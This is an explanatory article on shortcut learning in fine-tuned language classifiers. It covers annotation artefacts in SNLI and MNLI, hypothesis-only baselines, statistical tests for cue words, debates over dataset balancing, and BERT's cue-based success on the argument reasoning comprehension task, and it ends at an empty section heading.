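# Shortcut learning in fine-tuned language understanding models and the counterexample test sets that expose it

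## What a shortcut is and why an ordinary test set misses it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model learns a rule that works on its training data but is not the task its developers intended. Many well-documented cases concern text classifiers, which take a sentence or a pair of sentences and output one of a few labels. Such a classifier can score above 90% on the standard test for its task and below 40% on another test of the same task. Most of the classic experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and use models with fewer than a billion parameters, the size range that Du, He and colleagues (2022) chose for their survey, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. More recently, eight large language models kept some of their accuracy on a familiar benchmark when every noun was removed from the input, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in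 *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, attribute much of that remaining accuracy to dataset shortcuts.

### From pretrained encoder to classifier

Most of these classifiers start from a pretrained encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors of numbers and has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text. The best known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, masked most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The two versions of BERT have 110 million and 340 million parameters. Liu, Ott and colleagues (*RoBERTa*, 2019) concluded that BERT was badly undertrained and released RoBERTa, which they trained more thoroughly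 with much the same method.

Fine-tuning turns the encoder into a classifier. The developer puts a special marker in front of each input and, for a two-sentence task, joins the sentences into one sequence with a separator between them. The encoder produces a vector *C* at the marker's position. The developer adds a single new layer, a matrix *W* with one row per label, and computes the label probabilities as softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where the softmax function converts scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Training on labelled examples then adjusts *W* and all the pretrained parameters together to make the correct labels more probable. Three passes over the labelled data were enough for the classification tasks that Devlin and colleagues tried, and each result took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

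In fine-tuning, the labelled examples are the only description of the task. Any rule that reproduces the labels therefore lowers the training error, whether or not it is the rule the developer intended.

Three tasks recur in the experiments. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowd workers an example with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". It entails "There are animals outdoors", is neutral toward "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". Their dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs. MNLI followed in 2018 with text from several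 genres.

Sentiment classification is the task of labelling a text as favourable or unfavourable. A favourable text, such as "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", is labelled positive. Paraphrase identification is the task of determining whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Flights from New York to Florida" means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC", but not the same as "Flights from Florida to New York", even though the last contains the same words as the first.

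### Shortcuts, spurious correlations and artefacts

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was reacting to small, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Machine learning researchers later used "Clever Hans effect", among other names, for models that succeed in a similar way. In 2020, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped these phenomena under the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*.

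Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on fresh data from the same source, but fails when the data change in ways that should not matter. The intended rule keeps working after such changes, while a rule that fits only the training data is mere memorisation. They illustrate this with a small network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of this kind very well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned the positions. Shape, position and the number of white pixels would all have separated the training pictures. Shape is the right answer only because people expect it to be, so whether a rule counts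 as a shortcut depends on what someone intended the model to learn.

Du and colleagues distinguish four kinds of cues in language data that classifiers have come to rely on: particular words, such as "never" as a sign of contradiction; the overlap between two texts; the position of the answer in a passage; and the style of the writing.

Such a cue is usually a shortcut because of a spurious correlation, a term whose meaning is less settled. A loose definition that fits most of the experiments is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the data but is not part of what makes the label correct. Statisticians often mean something narrower, a correlation without a causal link. Such a correlation can still be reliable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and night-time light, which vary together because the moon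 affects both. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the correlation is stable and could be useful for prediction.

Language processing researchers disagree about when a correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that it always is, because context can always reverse what a word contributes. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, tests this against the sentence "the pizza was amazing", supposing that reviewers tend to like pizza. On Gardner's definition, "pizza" and "amazing" are equally spurious signs of a positive review. On a causal definition, only "pizza" is spurious, because replacing it with "movie" leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it.

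Eisenstein then builds a toy grammar in which neither definition implies the other. A food's name can predict the sentiment even though changing it never alters the correct label. If negated and plain verbs are equally common in positive and negative reviews, the verb alone does not predict the sentiment, but switching "is" to "isn't" reverses it. On this argument, statistics cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task.

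In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make the causal view more exact with two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if one replaced the feature in an example that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the feature into an example that lacks both would produce the label. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and they acknowledge that this makes nearly every feature in language somewhat spurious. The two quantities help distinguish spurious features a model should ignore from those it needs. "Spielberg" in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, so a good model should ignore it. The "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for that sentence to contradict "The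 differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", though the word is far from sufficient for contradiction in general. A model that ignored "not" would do worse at the task, but a model that treats the word as enough to establish contradiction is also making a mistake.

An annotation artefact is a spurious correlation that comes from the way people wrote or labelled a dataset. For instance, Du and colleagues note that crowd workers asked to write an entailed hypothesis tend to drop words from the premise. High word overlap between the two sentences then becomes associated with entailment.

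A counterexample is an input for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. Suppose the shortcut is to predict contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "never". The premise "The shop is always shut on Sundays" and the hypothesis "The shop never opens on Sundays" form a counterexample, because the correct label is entailment.

### Why the ordinary score hides the problem

Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their dataset. Inputs and labels then follow the same joint distribution in training and testing, *P*train(*X*, *Y*) = *P*test(*X*, *Y*), so the test data contain the same artefacts as the training data at about the same rate. Researchers call this an in-distribution test set. It detects memorisation well, but it can expose a shortcut only through the counterexamples it contains, which may be few.

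Take a test of 1,000 items in which some cue agrees with the correct label 900 times, and compare two models.

| | Cue agrees with label (900 items) | Counterexamples (100 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only follows the cue | 900 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 900 right (90%) |
| Model that does the task with 10% random error | 810 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |

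The overall score does not distinguish these models. In general, if a share *p* of the test items are counterexamples, a model with accuracy *a* on the other items and *b* on the counterexamples scores (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, so *b* affects the score less when *p* is small. With 10 counterexamples instead of 100, the cue-following model would score 99% and rank well above the model that does the task.

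Paraphrase identification offers a real case with similar proportions. The Quora Question Pairs dataset contains about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found only about 1,000 pairs in which both questions use the same words, and 80% of these were paraphrases. They therefore generated new pairs by swapping words within sentences and had five people judge each pair. A BERT model fine-tuned on the Quora data scored 90.5% on the ordinary Quora test and 33.5% on the new pairs derived from Quora. About 31% of those new pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have scored nearly as well.

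When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 of their own pairs to the training data, BERT's score on the new test rose to 85.0%, and its Quora score did not change. A simpler model that mostly ignores word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT was able to learn the distinction, but the original training data had few examples that required it to.

Few models rely on a cue as completely as the cue-follower in the table. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MNLI into six groups, according to which of the three labels an example had and whether it contained a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing"). Entailments with a negation word made up fewer than 1% of the training examples. A fine-tuned BERT was right on 82.5% of the test items overall and on 65.7% in its worst group. The worst-group accuracy is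 substantially lower but still well above zero, which suggests that the model combines the cue with other evidence.

### Ways of building counterexamples

An ordinary dataset seldom contains enough counterexamples for a precise measurement, so researchers make them or look for other ways to expose the shortcut. The main methods are these:

- Hide part of the input, as with a hypothesis-only classifier, which never receives the premise, and keep the items it gets wrong as a harder test.
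- Fill templates, so that a program generates many sentences on which the suspected shortcut fails, as in the HANS test set for NLI.
- Edit existing items so that the label changes, as experts do by hand for contrast sets.
- Edit existing items so that the label does not change, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage.
- Have people write new items against a current model and keep those that fool it.

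Hiding part of the input can quickly reveal a shortcut and requires no new test sentences. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on one task of the bAbI reading test. A model that received the questions without the passages scored 91%, compared with 93% for the best ordinary model.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls a minimal edit a "sensitivity test" if it should change the prediction and an "invariance test" if it should not. Swapping the director's name in a film review is a sound invariance test, but deleting "not" from a hypothesis isn't, because the correct label will probably change too. Testing whether a model treats "not" as sufficient for contradiction requires examples that contain the word but have other labels.

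Counterexamples inevitably differ from the original examples in more than the label, which makes low scores harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues tested models on sentence pairs that have high word overlap but are not entailments. BERT-base classified 82.5% of such pairs from MNLI correctly, but 12.9% of those from HANS. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 93.6% and 56.2%. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the drop may come partly from unfamiliar grammar and only partly from reliance on overlap.

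A cue can predict labels in the training data without the model using it. In MNLI, for example, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this doesn't show that a model trained on MNLI relies on the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) selected ten cues associated with MNLI labels, had a language model edit each cue out of example pairs while keeping the relation between the sentences, and measured how far a classifier's probability for the associated label fell. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was about 10. The measured effects are upper limits for each cue, because the edits can disturb other properties of a sentence and often removed several cues at once.

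Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same test on two sets of film reviews. The 13 word cues they could check predicted the labels strongly, but the test found none that the model exploited as a shortcut. The researchers had expected this, because words of praise and complaint express the very sentiment the model is meant to identify. The result is based on a single training run of BERT.

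## How crowd workers' wording gave away the labels in SNLI and MNLI

Many of the cues in SNLI and MNLI come from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues recruited about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the hypotheses. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used the same procedure for MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their 387 workers wrote hypotheses for sentences from ten sources, including fiction, telephone conversations, travel guides and government documents.

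This protocol splits the data equally among the three labels. However, workers know the label before they write, and the quickest way to write a sentence for a given label is often the same across premises. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with three SNLI hypotheses for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

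| Label | Hypothesis | Likely strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Leave out gender and make the number vague |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

The instructions may have encouraged these habits. They included an example premise about two dogs. Its entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", uses general words and omits the number, while its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose by saying that puppies are running "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example primed the workers, because "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

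Bowman and colleagues checked the labels of about a tenth of the pairs by having four more workers label each one. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these pairs. This kind of check catches wrong labels but not artefacts. All three hypotheses in the table have the correct label, but negations, purposes and vague numbers each occur much more often with one label than with the others, and this pattern is visible only across the whole dataset.

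### A classifier that never sees the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. They used fastText, a simple program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. The classifier labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on text from the same sources as the training data and 52.3% on text from other sources, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

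To find the words responsible, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(*word*, *label*) = log [ *p*(*word*, *label*) / ( *p*(*word*) · *p*(*label*) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were independent. PMI is therefore zero for a word with no association with the label and positive for a word that occurs with it more often than chance would predict. The researchers first added 100 to every count, which keeps very rare words from dominating the list.

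The words with the highest PMI suggest how the workers went about the task:

- **Entailment:** general words such as "animal" and "instrument", which can stand in for "dog" and "guitar", and approximations such as "some" and "at least".
- **Neutral:** added details such as "tall", "sad" and "popular", superlatives such as "favorite" and "most", and the word "because".
- **Contradiction:** negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". In SNLI the list also includes "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

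Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

None of the giveaway words is very common. Even the most frequent of the five words most typical of contradiction in SNLI occurs in only 3.2% of contradictions. To reach 67% accuracy, a classifier has to pick up many cues that each cover a small part of the data.

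### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set in two. They called an item easy if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not. They tested three of the best NLI models of the time, all of which see both sentences, on the two parts (accuracy in %; the MNLI figures are for text from the same sources as the training data):

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
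|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Every model scored at least 20 points lower on the hard items. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts and that their overall scores exaggerate their ability to recognise entailment.

The gap fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The easy part contains the most typical hypotheses, such as contradictions that say someone is sleeping, and a model that properly compared the two sentences might find these easier too. The models also scored well above zero on the hard part, where the fastText classifier scores zero by definition. DIIN was right on 72.7% of the hard SNLI items, so it probably made considerable use of the premise.

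Training only on hard items would not be a simple fix. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a cue for entailment and neutral instead. Easy items can also teach a model facts it needs, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore thought it might be better to balance the cues across the labels than to eliminate them.

### The same test on ten datasets

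Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. They took InferSent, a neural network for NLI, and trained a version of it on the hypotheses alone. Accuracy is in %, on the test set except for MNLI, where it is on the development set:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only | Most common label |
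|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers writing for a given label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | Workers writing for a given label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers, as statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatically generated everyday inferences | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| SICK | Rule-based rewrites of existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| ADD-1 | Sentences with one adjective more or less | 85.3 | 85.3 |
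| SPR | Template statements about participants in an event | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| FN+ | Sentences with an automatic one-word paraphrase | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| DPR | Sentences with a noun in place of a pronoun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Relative to that baseline, the gains were largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people were asked to write, but some of the others contained cues from different sources. In FN+, an unsuitable automatic paraphrase often produces an ungrammatical sentence, so bad grammar is a sign of non-entailment. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly and found that 88% of the 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 that were not entailed.

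In SPR, by contrast, the hypotheses include statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can guess which is true without a premise. The hypothesis-only model scored higher on SPR than the best published full model's 80.6%. A model that guesses this way is using regularities of the real world, which is hardly an error, but such items are of little use for testing inference from a premise.

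### A statistical test for single words

PMI ranks words by how strongly they favour a label, but it has no principled threshold for calling a word an artefact. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed one in *Competency Problems*, based on their view that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as a task in which no word on its own carries information about the label. If such a task has three equally common labels, each word should occur with each label a third of the time.

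They explain why real datasets deviate from this with a simple model of biased writing for two labels. A person draws examples from an unbiased source, but whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the person discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. The favoured label then makes up 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining examples with that word. This share is 1/2 if the person discards nothing, 2/3 if the person discards half of the unwelcome examples, and approaches 1 as *r* does. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

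For detection, they use a standard test of proportions:

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p* is the share of those occurrences with the given label, and *p*₀ is the share expected without bias. Suppose a word occurs 900 times in SNLI and 40% of these occurrences are in contradictions. With *p*₀ = 1/3, the denominator is √(0.2222/900) ≈ 0.0157, so *z* ≈ 0.0667/0.0157 ≈ 4.2. Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 90,000 tries.

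That would be overwhelming evidence if the word had been chosen in advance. But Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, and some of them will deviate strongly by chance. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (here 0.01) by the number of tests. This raises the threshold for *z* to about 4.96, which the word in the example doesn't reach. At the same 40% share, it would need about 1,230 occurrences to pass.

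The test gives more weight to frequency than PMI does. A word that occurs only 15 times, 12 of them in contradictions, has a much higher PMI (before any smoothing) than the word in the example, but a lower *z*, about 3.8. So Gardner and colleagues found artefacts among very common words. The two with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to", as one would expect if workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding a purpose.

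They also looked for an effect on a trained model. They gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that single-word inputs are unrealistic, so the words may have a different effect in context.

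### Objections to balancing every word

Eisenstein objects that language would fail this test even if no writer were biased. In his toy grammar of restaurant reviews, every word is uninformative only if reviewers like all foods equally and negated and plain verbs are equally common in both positive and negative reviews. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so real text will almost never satisfy them all. He would therefore focus on words that predict the label even though changing them would not alter it, such as actors' names in a film review.

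In NLI, the label can depend even on a word as suspicious as "cat". If the premise is about a running dog, changing "A cat is running" to "A dog is running" turns a contradiction into an entailment. Joshi and colleagues argue that such features are more common in language tasks than ones the label doesn't depend on.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that single words should be uninformative and show that this would not be enough. They imagine a sentiment dataset with four training examples:

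| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the dataset is perfectly balanced. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases and label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on. But combinations of words also carry meaning. If "not good" had to be positive as often as negative, no model could learn what "not" does. If every combination up to the length of the longest text were balanced, there would be nothing left to learn.

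Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People usually like receiving gifts, and a reader who knows this can understand a text that doesn't mention how the recipient felt. Balancing such regularities out of a dataset would keep models from learning reasonable default assumptions. They prefer to add training examples with negation, sarcasm and similar contexts, and to let models abstain when a text is ambiguous. They grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation.

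Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues agree that the word "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to sort film reviews, but they want to control for it when testing whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. The argument about default assumptions therefore applies most strongly to balanced training sets. Balancing a test set takes no knowledge away from a model, although the set can still contain cues made up of several words.

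### Interpreting a hypothesis-only score

The success of a hypothesis-only classifier shows that the hypotheses contain cues to the label. But the model being evaluated is a separate one that also sees the premise, and it does not necessarily use those cues.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They picked SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, since these are the most likely to contain artefacts. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a green field. The new premise put her on the ox's back in the Sahara, which changed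 the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data correctly labelled 76% to 90% of the edited items for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. Each figure comes from 50 items, so the exact values are uncertain, but the 42% is too far below the rest to be due to sampling error. The paper's title is somewhat too strong. The model clearly used the premise, but it often failed to recognise an entailment when the hypothesis had been written as neutral.

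Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They replaced the premise with one from a randomly chosen example, which almost always makes neutral the correct label. They checked 50 such pairs by hand from each of three NLI datasets and found no exceptions. A model that still predicts entailment or contradiction after the swap is probably relying on the hypothesis. They tested models on ten datasets for NLI and other tasks with two-part inputs, and found that how much models relied on one part depended mainly on the dataset. Some models ignored cues that were plainly present in their training data.

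A low hypothesis-only score is no guarantee either, because a cue may be spread over both sentences. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed an extreme case in which the premise and the hypothesis are each a single code word:

| | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
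| Premise C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Neither word alone predicts the label, so a model given only one of them can't do better than chance. Given both, it can score 100% by memorising the nine combinations, without any inference.

They found a milder form of this in SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 88.28% with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone. When the researchers added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, the score rose to 74.6%, so one word was enough to solve about 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but BERT could learn to predict one from similar training examples in which children smile at cameras.

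### Designing new datasets against known cues

Dataset builders now often screen for such cues during construction. They commonly run a classifier over candidate examples and discard those it gets right. Datasets filtered this way have not stayed difficult for long. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that scores on HellaSwag, a filtered test of common sense, rose from 47% at its release to 93%. They suspect that stronger models find subtler cues, though some of the improvement may well be real.

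Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-NLI*, combined filtering with rules for writing. Their dataset tests cultural knowledge about eight Southeast Asian countries. The language model GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences, and 27 native speakers reviewed them. The prompt included rules against artefacts familiar from SNLI:

- The hypotheses for one premise may differ in length by at most four words.
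- An entailed hypothesis must not repeat many words from the premise or just swap a specific noun for a general one.
- A contradiction must not come from simply adding "not" or "no".
- A neutral hypothesis must not contain hedges such as "might" or "possibly".

Even so, most of the output was too easy. The researchers ran a word-counting classifier and DeBERTa-v3, a stronger relative of BERT, over 23,712 pairs, and only 2.07% passed both checks in the first round. GPT-5.2 then rewrote the pairs that failed, under stricter rules, for up to four rounds. The finished dataset has 1,443 "normal" pairs, which passed without a rewrite, and 717 "hard" pairs, which passed after at least one.

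To see what cues remained, the researchers tried two crude rules on the English version. One predicts entailment when the sentences share many words, contradiction when they share a moderate number and neutral when they share few. The other does the same with the length of the hypothesis, from longest to shortest. The scores are weighted F1, a measure out of 100 that takes account of both missed items and false alarms for each label:

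| Rule | Before filtering | Normal set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 56.95 | 54.09 | 39.66 |
| Hypothesis length | 51.02 | 39.02 | 54.04 |

Filtering made word overlap much less useful on the hard set but barely changed its result on the normal set. The length rule, by contrast, did slightly better on the hard set than on the unfiltered data. Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute this to the large share of entailments in the hard set. Gururangan and colleagues had warned of this kind of side effect, in which removing examples with one cue creates another.

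Chomphooyod and colleagues also ran a hypothesis-only check with two versions of the language model Gemma. Without the premise, the models' F1 fell to between 21 and 29. They compare this with a random baseline of 33.3 and conclude that SEA-NLI is robust against simple artefacts. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model that always answered "neutral", a sensible response to a missing premise, would be right on a third of a balanced dataset but have a weighted F1 of only about 17. More importantly, the Gemma models were prompted without any training on SEA-NLI, so they could not learn which wordings go with which labels, whereas the fastText classifier had learned this from SNLI's training data.

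## The argument comprehension test on which BERT fell from 77% to chance

Crowd workers' habits also shaped a much smaller dataset, which tests whether a model can find the unstated assumption in an argument. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017) took its arguments from readers' comments on the New York Times website. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants, or unstated assumptions. The correct warrant makes the reason support the claim, while the alternative makes the same reason support the opposite claim. The model has to choose between them, so guessing scores 50%.

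Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, give this example:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason for the claim | People can choose not to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Alternative warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

If every other search engine sent its users to Google, people would have no real choice, and the reason would no longer support the claim. Seeing this requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how consumer choice relates to monopoly. Benjamin Heinzerling, in The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), finds the example a bit unfortunate because it depends on a strange use of "redirect".

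The workers first wrote the alternative warrant, explaining how the reason could support the opposite claim. They then changed as little of it as possible to get a warrant for the original claim. The dataset has 1,970 items: 1,210 for training, 316 for development and 444 for testing. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) describes a public competition on the task, in which the best of the 21 systems scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%.

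Niven and Kao fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 20 times with different random seeds. The model scored each warrant together with the claim and the reason, then chose the warrant with the higher score. The best run got 77.0% of the test items right, while untrained people averaged 79.8%. The result was surprising because the arguments require world knowledge that 1,210 training items can hardly supply.

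But the comparison favors BERT because it sets the best of 20 runs against the average person. The median run scored 71.2%, the same as the winner of the competition. In five runs, BERT failed to learn and stayed close to chance.

### How much one word gives away

Niven and Kao suspected that BERT was choosing warrants by their wording. They measured the value of a cue *k*, which is a word or a two-word sequence, with three quantities:

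- **Applicability**, α*ₖ*, is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other.
- **Productivity**, π*ₖ*, is the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct.
- **Coverage**, ξ*ₖ* = α*ₖ*/*n*, is the share of all *n* items to which the cue applies.

With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest single-word cue was "not". Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* that workers typically turned one warrant into the other by inserting this word. They wrote the correct warrant second, which probably explains why "not" occurs more often in correct warrants.

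Consider a rule that picks the warrant with "not" when only one of them has it, and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 1/2 + ξ(π − 1/2).

Applied to the values that Niven and Kao report, the formula gives:

| Part of the data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 59.9% |
| Development | 0.62 | 0.44 | 55.3% |
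| Test | 0.52 | 0.77 | 51.5% |
| All | 0.61 | 0.64 | 57.0% |

The word "not" is a fairly good guide in the training data but nearly useless on the test set, where a rule based on it would get only about seven more items right than guessing. One word therefore can't explain a score of 77%, or even 60%. Niven and Kao found other single-word cues, including "is", "do" and "are", as well as the phrase "will not", but the other single words were less useful overall. They also found that "not" played a smaller part in the items that were easy for BERT than in those that were easy for two simpler models. If BERT's score came from cues, BERT must have combined many of them.

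### Removing the claim and the reason

To measure the combined effect of such cues, Niven and Kao trained BERT on incomplete items, much as others had trained hypothesis-only classifiers for NLI. Without the claim, the item contains nothing that makes one warrant correct, because each warrant connects the reason to one of two opposite claims. The scores are test accuracy in %, over repeated runs:

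| Input | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2 | 77.0 |
| Warrants only | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| Claim and warrants | 50.3 | 73.2 |

BERT's best run scores 71% when given the warrants alone. Comparing best runs, Niven and Kao find that the reason adds four points and the claim adds two, which accounts for the full 77%. They conclude that spurious cues explain BERT's entire performance.

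The medians do not support this sum, since adding the reason to the warrants lowers the median score by 10 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17. Extra input doesn't remove any cues, so the low medians probably reflect runs that failed to train. The differences between best runs are unreliable too. Niven and Kao later fixed a bug in how their code set the random seeds and repeated some of the experiments. The smaller BERT's best score rose from 68.5% to 72.5%, a change as large as the gain they had attributed to the reason. Even if the gains were measured exactly, they might not add up, because the cues in the reason and the claim may overlap.

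The median run with full input scored 21.2 points above chance, and the median run with only the warrants scored 17.5 points above it. BERT could therefore have achieved most of its margin over chance without seeing an argument. The remaining 3.7 points could come from additional cues, some understanding of the arguments, or random variation between runs, since the successful full-input runs had a standard deviation of about 4 points.

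The evidence is clearer for the two simpler models, one that averages word vectors and a BiLSTM, which reads the words in order. Their median accuracies were 56.9% and 55.2% with full input, and 57.2% and 54.7% with the warrants alone, so the claims and reasons made almost no difference.

A model that looks only at the warrants could choose between them without relying on words like "not". In the Google example, the correct warrant is also the true one, so a model that knows something about search engines could prefer it for that reason. The model would then be using knowledge of the world, but it still wouldn't be understanding the argument.

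### The mirrored test set

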